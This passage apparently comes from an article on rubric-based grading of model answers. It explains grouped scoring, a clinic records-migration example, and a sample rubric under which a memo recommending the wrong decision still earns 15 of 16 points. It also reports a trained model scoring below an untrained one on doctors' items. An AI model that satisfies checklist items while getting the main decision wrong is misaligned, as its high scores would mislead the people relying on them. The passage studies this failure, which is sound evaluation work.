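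The proposed remedy is to group the items and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every item in it. Suppose the clinic's list has six items of equal weight. Three protect the records (a backup, a trial and a check of the entries), and three prepare the staff (a week's notice, a printed schedule and a contact for questions). A plan that lacks only the backup gets 5/6, or 0.83, when we score each item separately. With groups, it loses all credit for protecting the records and gets 3/6, or 0.50.

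Grouping the medical items without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss on the doctors' items. Having a judge read the whole list and give one score recovered nearly 40 percent, so keeping the list still allows some of the benefit of overall judgement. The full method also gives each group a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. It raised the doctors' score to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

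### Can a bad plan pass every item?

Checking against a list can miss a wrong main decision if the list leaves that decision out, and can barely penalize it if the list gives it too little weight. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) has a sample rubric for a memo on whether to freeze a piece of software for outside review. The bad version gives 5 points for the right filename, 5 for reporting an error figure, 5 for clear headings and 1 for recommending that the freeze continue. A memo that recommends the opposite can get 15 of the 16 points. The good version gives 5 points for the recommendation and 4 for everything else, so the same memo gets at most 4 out of 9.

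The clinic's plan would pass the five-item list if the writer corrected the date, added the notice and the backup, and printed Saturday's schedule before the old system closed. But six people would still spend four weeks typing records that the old system could have exported to a file.

Medical rubrics work better when the main decision is predictable. Farrow and colleagues found that rubrics often included items for choosing the wrong treatment or failing to send a patient to urgent care, because the rubric's writer knew the right decision. The clinic could add the item "uses the old system's export", but the list's writer would have to know that the export exists, and the request doesn't mention it.

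A plan to retype the records for a good reason, such as old records full of misspelled names, would also fail that item. "Explains why the records can't be exported, if it doesn't export them" would be fairer, but the checker would then have to judge whether the explanation was good instead of just looking for a word in the plan.
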